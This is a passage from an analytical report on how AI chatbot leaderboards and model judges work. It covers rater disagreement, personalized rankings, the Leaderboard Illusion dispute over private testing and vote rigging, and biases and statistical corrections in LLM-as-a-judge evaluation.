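If the wrong answer is more polished and s is 0.6, 60% of the raters who miss the error will prefer it. The correct answer then gets 70% of the votes when half the raters notice the error, and it keeps its majority if more than one in six notice. So raters can miss most errors and still produce a ranking that broadly follows accuracy. But if nobody notices, the correct answer gets only 40%, and collecting more votes makes the wrong result look more certain.

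The share of raters who notice an error depends on the prompt as well as the rater. A user who runs code or asks about her own job may see a mistake immediately, while someone asking about an unfamiliar illness may have no way to spot it. The share also depends on how the developer trained the model. Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers misled people far less often when models were trained on verified correctness rather than on a stand-in for human approval.

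## How much does a ranking depend on who votes and which models are entered?

Different groups of voters tend to agree on which models are strong but often disagree about which of those is best. Companies can also improve a model's rank by testing several versions privately and releasing the one that voters like most. Either effect may be only a few rating points, but that is enough to change the order near the top of the Arena leaderboard.

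### Personal rankings

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) made a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in a public set of Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. They correlated each person's ranking with the overall one, using only the models that person had judged. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, with individual values ranging from −0.32 to 0.90, and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

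That conclusion is too strong for the data, because much of the Elo result could be noise. These people wrote an average of about 59 prompts each, and there were 20 models, so one person's rating of a model typically rests on about six votes. By the rule of thumb for Arena's intervals (680 divided by the square root of the number of votes), that rating's margin of error is about ±280 points. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points and all 115 people had exactly the same taste, noise alone would still reduce the correlation to about 0.57 for someone with 59 votes, and to about 0.4 for someone with 25.

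The Bradley-Terry result is even harder to interpret. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that this method is more sensitive to individual taste, but both methods used the same votes, so real differences in taste should have lowered both correlations. More likely, Bradley-Terry scores are unreliable with so few votes. For example, a model that has won its only battle gets an extremely high score.

The 115 people differed in what they asked and how they wrote. One asked mainly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. Some wrote formal, complete sentences and others typed fragments. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a program to predict a person's model ratings from these features. Its average error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry scores than the error from predicting the average ratings for everyone. But they tested it on only 18 people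 and chose its design by its performance on the same 18, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

Fradkin and colleagues used all the Arena votes they analysed to estimate how much users' tastes vary, which avoided relying on tiny samples from individual users. They then simulated users with those tastes and worked out which of ten models would suit each one best. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but 53% of simulated users had a different favourite. The difference was often slight, however. Giving each user their own best model would beat giving everyone Gemini in only 55% of comparisons, or about 59% for users whose model changed.

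Even these figures may overstate how much people differ. The analysis treats each vote as coming from a different person, so it can't separate differences between people from changes in what one person wants, such as a table one day and a short paragraph the next.

### Recruited raters

Arena's voters choose to take part, and the site's public data include very little information about them. To find out whether different voters would produce a different ranking, researchers have recruited raters and recorded who they are.

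For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of the UK and the US. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants saw up to four answers to their first prompt and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would have less influence on the ratings.

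Some models' ranks differed considerably between regions. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the US, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower here than in Chatbot Arena.

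Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models varied a lot, and the figures quoted above are the largest moves among 21 models. Kirk and colleagues also asked PRISM participants to spend two thirds of their conversations on their values or on controversial subjects, where people disagree most. People might agree more about answers to practical requests, such as help with spreadsheets.

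The study also used its US sample to simulate panels of 100 people choosing a model for everyone. Each panel picked the model with the highest average rating, and the researchers checked how well it suited others. Panels of men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Models chosen by panels of white people suited the whole sample at least as well as those chosen by mixed panels, but suited non-white participants less well.

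*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a larger study, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the UK and the US compared 28 models. The study comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and so has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. Each person talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose a winner overall and on four qualities. The researchers grouped people by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data.

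Age made the most difference to a model's rank. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among the older groups in both countries.

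Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a move of two or three places among them may reflect a very small difference in preference. But noise affects all three kinds of group, so it is unlikely to explain why age has a larger effect. Petrova and colleagues found that rankings also depend on what raters are asked to judge. Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, probably because an ordinary chat about cooking or sport gives people little to judge by.

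Arena's public data identify voters only by the language of their prompts. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped voters by language and looked for pairs of models that different groups ranked in opposite orders. For the five most disputed pairs, two groups chosen at random, with larger groups more likely to be chosen, disagreed about the winner 42% to 47% of the time. Groups writing in languages other than English liked Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning, although Opus was stronger overall. These are the most extreme pairs, so they are weak evidence of how often groups disagree in general.

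Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing a mix of models instead of a single winner. Their method sets the proportions so that the mix does as well as possible with whichever group likes it least. On the Arena data, a method that used only the pooled votes chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When the researchers required good results in every language group, the mix contained four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it slightly in the best-served one.

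### First place with few first choices

A model can even lead a ranking when hardly anyone likes it best. Suppose 100 people have these preferences among three models:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 40 | C | B | A |
| 10 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |

In a vote between A and B, the 40 people in the first row choose A and the other 60 choose B. B also beats C by 60 to 40, while A and C tie at 50 each. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts B first, 70 points ahead of both A and C, even though only 20 of the 100 people like B best. B would still come first if only two people liked it best and the other 98 were split evenly between the first two rows.

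B may be a sensible choice for a company that has to give everyone the same assistant, since nobody ranks it last. But 80 of the 100 people would be happier with another model, and they can't tell this from the ranking.

PRISM has a real but less extreme case. In its US sample, people who saw the most frequently chosen model alongside three others preferred it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred one of the other three more than half the time.

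### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Rankings also depend on how companies select the models they enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Chatbot Arena of giving a few large companies an unfair advantage, after analysing about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to be getting too few battles.

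The researchers' main complaint was that a company could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, compare their scores, and release only the best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that can read images. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

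The study also found large differences in how often models appeared. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the small company Reka took part in more than 3.3%. More battles make a model's rating more precise. They also provide more data to a company that runs its own model, because it receives every prompt that users send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download, though without everything needed to recreate them) had together received 29.7%. When Cohere went from one test version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

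The researchers trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tests. But Arena-Hard uses a model judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the model's rating from human votes would have risen.

The arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. About 64% of those 205 were open-weight or fully open-source. A retired model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones, so its rating may end up based on opponents and prompts that are no longer typical.

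### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a model's true rating is 1300, but chance makes its measured score either 1290 or 1310, with equal probability. If a company tests it once, the expected score is 1300. If it enters two identical copies and keeps the better score, it gets 1290 only when both copies are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected score is now

0.75 × 1310 + 0.25 × 1290 = 1305

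so the company has gained 5 points without improving anything. With five copies, the expected score is 1309.4.

Real errors roughly follow a bell curve, and they shrink as votes accumulate. The table shows how far the highest rating among several identical copies of a model would exceed their true rating on average, assuming Arena's usual margins of error.

| Copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
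|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by secretly entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising, but the company could still have published the higher score.

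Test versions usually differ from one another, so choosing the best one raises the score more. Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, though their margins of error just overlap. In simulations, the researchers found much larger gains than those in the table, but their summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives only about 50 points for 20.

### Arena's reply

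In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gains depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the versions' scores, and that this spread had nothing to do with real Arena data. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above. It added that this gain disappears as new users vote. If the old votes still count, an 11-point error would fall to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and about 1 point after 30,000.

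The two sides are partly measuring different things. A 50-point gain from picking the best of 20 versions implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while chance alone would give about 6 with 3,000 votes each. So most of the gain would come from real differences in popularity, and only about 3 of the 50 points would disappear with fresh votes. LMArena sees testing many versions as good because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues say it is unfair to companies that test only one version, and that it encourages companies to suit Arena's voters instead of making a generally better model. Both can be right, since a version that wins more votes really is more popular but may not be better at anything else.

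LMArena and the paper seem to disagree about open models' share of battles, mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena said the share was 40.9%, not 8.8%, but the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

LMArena still disagrees with Singh and colleagues about whether developers had equal access to private testing. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues had already pointed out that no academic laboratory had tested unreleased models there, which suggests that only some developers knew they could. Even if the same rule applies to everyone, it can favour large companies, because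 they have more versions to test. LMArena largely accepted the facts about unequal sampling. It shows the best models more often on purpose, because users prefer good answers.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score permanently, limit each developer to perhaps three test versions at once, retire open and closed models at the same rate, choose battles to reduce uncertainty, and list every model it removes. LMArena agreed to mark retired models and to say explicitly that everyone may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena also planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes cast after the release. That addresses the part of the gain from testing many versions that comes from chance, but not the advantage of having more versions to choose from.

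Arena didn't agree to publish the scores of rejected versions, and its 2026 policy still lets developers see the results of unreleased models privately. The software developer Simon Willison thought the missing scores were the most important omission. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), he asked for a note beside each leading model showing how many versions its maker had tested and how they had scored. Readers could then tell a company whose versions all did well from one that got a single high score in 27 attempts.

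### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had drawn attention to private testing a few weeks earlier. When Meta announced the model in April 2025, an experimental version ranked very high on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different version to the public. Willison recounts that the arena then published what he calls a "pseudo-apology" for letting this happen.

Testing one version and releasing another is a different problem from choosing the best of 27 versions. If a company releases the version it chose, new votes will eventually correct any luck in its score, but if it releases something else, more votes on the experimental version don't measure the model people can use. The experimental Maverick also fell when Arena adjusted for emoji and tone, so its style had probably won it some votes.

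In its first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the arena said it published scores only for models that developers release publicly. The Maverick case shows that this rule works only if someone checks that the scored version is the same as the released one. Singh and colleagues say there was no guarantee that the two matched.

### Dishonest votes

Anyone can vote on an arena, so someone might try to promote a model by voting dishonestly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed in simulations that malicious votes could change Chatbot Arena's rankings. The researchers reported the problem to the site's team in August 2024 and worked with them on defences.

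*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examined several defences against rigging. A site can suspend accounts that vote in suspiciously repetitive ways, compare each user's votes with the normal pattern, or discard votes that conflict with what is already known about the two models. Discarding conflicting votes reduced the effect of rigging but didn't eliminate it. It can also remove honest votes from people with unusual tastes, which makes voters seem to agree more than they do.

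A ranking is easiest to distort when the models are closely matched. In such cases, deleting as few as two votes has changed the leader. Moving a weak model to the top would take far more dishonest votes, which would be easier to notice.

### Who pays Arena

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that Arena's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December 2025. The revenue comes from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. Customers pay for what they use, so the income may not continue at that rate.

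Arena ranks some of its own customers. Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, says in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that even the appearance of influence could damage trust in the leaderboard. There is no public evidence that Arena sells places, and it has a strong reason to be fair, because its evaluations would be worth much less if people thought it did.

In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena answered charges of favouritism by saying that the same published rules apply to everyone. The reply predates the paid service, so it doesn't deal with paying customers. Payment could affect the rankings even without favouritism. A laboratory that can afford more private tests can compare more versions before release, and its best version will tend to rank higher than the single entry of a laboratory that can't afford them.

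## Can a model stand in for the human rater?

A model judge can often replace a human rater when two answers clearly differ in quality, or when it has a correct answer to check them against. It is much less reliable when the answers are close or the subject needs expertise. Its mistakes also tend to be biased in one direction, so collecting more verdicts doesn't cancel them out. A few hundred human votes can be used to measure and correct this bias, but this approach saves less human work than one might hope.

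### The prompt, the swap and the verdict

A model judge needs no special training. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions on what to consider. The judge usually writes a short explanation, then chooses A, B or a tie.

The judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so a careful evaluator runs the judge twice and swaps the answers the second time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, counted a win only when the judge picked the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Running the judge once on each pair, with the answers in random order, takes half as many runs and evens out the effect over a large set.

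A judge can also score one answer at a time. This scales better than comparing answers directly, which takes 45 pairings for ten models. But the scores are crude. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models score each answer ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50% of pairs and the same score as the other answer in about 43%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, partly fixes these problems by giving a finer, repeatable score.

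### The 2023 result

Zheng and colleagues collected six models' answers to the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench and compared GPT-4's judgements of them with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. This result did much to win acceptance for using models as judges.

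The 85% figure leaves out every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap, and these are likely to be the hard ones. The six models also ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training. GPT-4 agreed with people almost 100% of the time on the most lopsided pairings but only about 70% of the time on the closest, and a comparison of two leading models of 2026 is a close pairing.

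When people's votes differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included something they had missed, or may just have been persuasive.

### Hard and expert tasks

Later studies have found agreement between model judges and humans ranging from near-perfect to almost none. Model judges do best when they have clear criteria or an official answer. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act. A human reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 sampled decisions, although a true error rate of up to about 6% would also fit that result. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model judges scored three qualities, and on each they matched the combined labels of five experts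 about as well as the experts matched one another.

Model judges agree less with human raters on tasks where the model has to supply the expertise itself. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), model judges and subject experts agreed only about two thirds of the time, according to *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026). *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners when models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes.

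The final score can also be far off even when agreement is high. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. But nearly all the disagreements went the same way, because the judge rejected correct answers as too vague. People marked 72% of the answers correct, and the judge marked only 62% correct.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with, so a claim of agreement means little without that information. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. The crowd's average rating was reliable, so their ratings were not just noise. A judge 64 times larger didn't match them any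 better.

### Answer order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges on pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer was shown first.

The order of the answers has little effect on some newer judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Swapping the answers changed at most about 6 verdicts in 100, after subtracting the changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt again.

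The order of the answers can still change the verdict when the answers are close and the judge is weaker. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of science news of nearly the same length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Letting the judge answer "equal" and making it reflect on each criterion before deciding cut the inconsistency by 44% to 65%.

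Models of similar age also differ widely in how much order affects their choices. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 comparisons affected by order. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such comparisons and favoured the second summary much less strongly.

A model's verdict is almost useless if it changes when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with one objectively correct answer. The judges were right 60% to 69% of the time when their verdict stayed the same after the swap, and 47% to 51% of the time when it changed, which is about what guessing would give. Treating the changed verdicts as ties therefore loses almost no information.

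### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when the models wrote freely, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was close to a tenth of the article's length. After the rewrites, the longer summary won 57% of decided comparisons, and the average gap was about one word.

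Judges may since have come to penalise padding. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer in each pair, all five of the 2026 judges switched to the other answer in some cases. A judge that rewarded length would have kept choosing the padded answer. The prompt had told the judges to ignore length, so these switches were errors, but in the opposite direction from those of the 2023 judges.

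### Their own and related models' text

A model judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and human raters gave. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did and Claude v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias.

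Later evidence suggests that self-preference is real but often too small to change a ranking. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had three models judge the same systems against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. But it scored other systems generously too, and all three judges ranked the systems in the same order. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged answers.

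*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to its model family. If that is right, a judge might also favour models trained on similar data, and choosing a judge from a different company would only partly solve the problem.

### Answers the judge could not have produced

Judges are often weakest on questions that they can't answer themselves, which is where evaluators need them most. *JudgeBench* (2024) found that GPT-4o picked the correct answer in only 56.6% of its hard pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. The answers in the prompt misled it, even on some questions that it could solve on its own. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem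 separately, then showing it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3.

Weak judges can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two better models get the same 80 right plus some of the other 20. Model X gets 5 of those and model Y gets 10. If the judge's answers serve as the key, each extra correct answer counts as an error, so X scores 95 and Y scores 90. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking reverses whenever the models are strictly better than the judge in this way. Real models don't differ so neatly, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking was badly out of order, although Llama was right 79% of the time.

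The error can go the other way when the judge marks free text. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Yet two judges both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. The judges also rejected 25% to 29% of valid alternatives to the expected solution. They shared about two thirds of their errors, which is a problem for the proposal in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) to use a panel of different models, since a vote only removes mistakes the judges don't share.

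*Typed decision models*, a new kind of judge, return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found that eight of them were more consistent than the 2026 language models on repeated prompts and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. But they brought back some faults of earlier judges. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

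### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Two well-known benchmarks use a model judge to approximate arena votes. One of them, AlpacaEval, has 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. In its original version, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from another version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, which should make it harder to mislead. Among the ten assistants built from the same base model, Arena-Hard's ranking was close to the ranking from human votes.

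AlpacaEval's original win rate was easy to inflate. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own normal answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. They corrected this by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The "model" term is the gap in general strength between the tested model and the baseline. The "instruction" term allows for some prompts being harder for one model than another. The "length" term is

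φ × tanh(difference in length / its standard deviation)

where φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from being longer still. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, keep the other two, and average over all 805 instructions.

For example, suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. Tanh of 1 is 0.76, which the logistic function converts to a win rate of 68%. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%. Like Arena's style control, the regression works only if length differences vary, but it fits a separate length effect for each model.

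With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the same instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A system that picked the best of 16 samples from a small Mistral model and wrote very long answers fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

With the correction, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. Both figures are higher because the models varied greatly in strength, and the improvement is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.07). The stronger argument for the correction is that it makes the benchmark harder to game.

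The length correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. In a test, this trick raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the gain but still left the win rate at 12.2%.

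### Correcting the judge with human votes

Controlling for length removes one known bias. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects the total effect of all of them, known or not, by comparing the judge with people on a small random sample. The formula is

estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human − judge) on the small set

Suppose a model judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 pairs of answers and picks the new model's answer in 58% of them. On 500 other pairs from the same source, people pick the new model's answer in 52% and the judge picks it in 57%. The judge overstates the new model's win rate by 5 points on these pairs, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is 58 − 5 = 53%.

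The judge's uncorrected 58% has a margin of error of only about 1 point, so it looks very precise although it is probably several points too high. To find the real uncertainty, suppose the judge and the people agree on 80% of the 500 pairs. The human vote minus the judge's is 0 where they agree and either 1 or −1 where they don't. The variance of this difference is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975. The variance of the whole estimate is

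0.1975 / 500 + (0.58 × 0.42) / 10,000 = 0.000419

and its square root gives a standard error of 2.05 percentage points. The 500 human votes alone would give 52%, with a variance of 0.52 × 0.48 / 500 = 0.000499 and a standard error of 2.23 points. Getting from 2.23 to 2.05 with human votes alone would take about 595 of them. All 10,000 automatic verdicts are therefore worth about 95 extra human votes. Another million would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 pairs used to measure the judge's error.

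A weighted average of the corrected estimate (53%) and the plain human result (52%) does better, with weights chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.58, which gives 52.6% with a standard error of 1.81 points. The judge now reduces the error as much as about 260 extra human votes would.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind beats the weighted version. They also prove that if the judge is no better than the model it grades, the automatic verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The proof assumes that each score is either right or wrong (or a win or a loss), that the labelled examples are a random sample, and that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds.

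The worked example doesn't meet the last condition, because the judge's agreement is 80% and the new model's win rate is only 52%. The condition makes most sense for tests with right answers, where both numbers measure ability. A 52% win rate just means the two models are well matched.

A more general bound from the same work still applies. Automatic verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.36, so the multiplier is at most 1.56, and the 500 votes can never be worth more than about 780. When people and the judge both split their verdicts evenly between two models, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives these limits:

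| Agreement between judge and human votes | Greatest multiplier | Most that 500 votes can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.19 | 595 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 781 |
| 85% | 1.96 | 980 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 1,389 |
| 95% | 5.26 | 2,632 |

Two people agreed on about 81% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties. Adding a judge that matched individual votes as well as another person does would therefore be less useful than doubling the number of human votes. Dorner and colleagues found that adding GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench came close to the benefit of twice as many human votes for some models, but never reached it. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

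There are ways to save more. Judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat in the MMLU experiments. The factor-of-two limit also doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adjusts the estimate using what is known about how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. The proof of the limit doesn't depend on the judge being a model, so the limit also applies to crowd workers standing in for experts.

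### When may a judge replace an annotator?

Prediction-powered inference always needs some human votes on the model being tested, because a judge may score one model too high and another too low. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for researchers who want to know whether a judge can take over the labelling altogether. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining people as well as the missing person did, with a small allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge passes if it does so for at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

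That test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out most preference data, where thousands of voters each judge a few pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each item, it draws three human labels, then replaces one with the judge's. It measures agreement within the all-human and mixed panels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and repeats this on many resampled sets of items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, disagreement is no more than 10% higher in the mixed panel than in the all-human one. For example, if the all-human panel's agreement is 0.60, the mixed panel's can be as low as 0.56.

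They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, mostly of text and images. The judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each, though some of that gain may be luck because the best prompt was picked afterwards. Results varied greatly by task. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about loneliness, where people's agreement was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a judge passed.

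One of the datasets, MultiPref, consists of people's preferences between model answers. Agreement among the three human raters was only 0.28, and it rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of them. In most of the other preference datasets, which covered images, video and speech, human agreement was below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when agreement is that low, because a judge that answers at random can pass once human agreement falls below 0.1.

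A judge can also pass by following the majority. In simulations where a large group and a small group held different views, a judge that followed the large group usually passed. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately when minority views are important, but this requires at least three labels per item from every group. A similar problem arises when researchers reduce people's ratings to a single "correct" label, which is common practice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that when people had good reasons to disagree, this could lead researchers to choose a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one they would have chosen by comparing judges with the full range of human ratings.

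## Have people really preferred cheaper ensembles to GPT-4?

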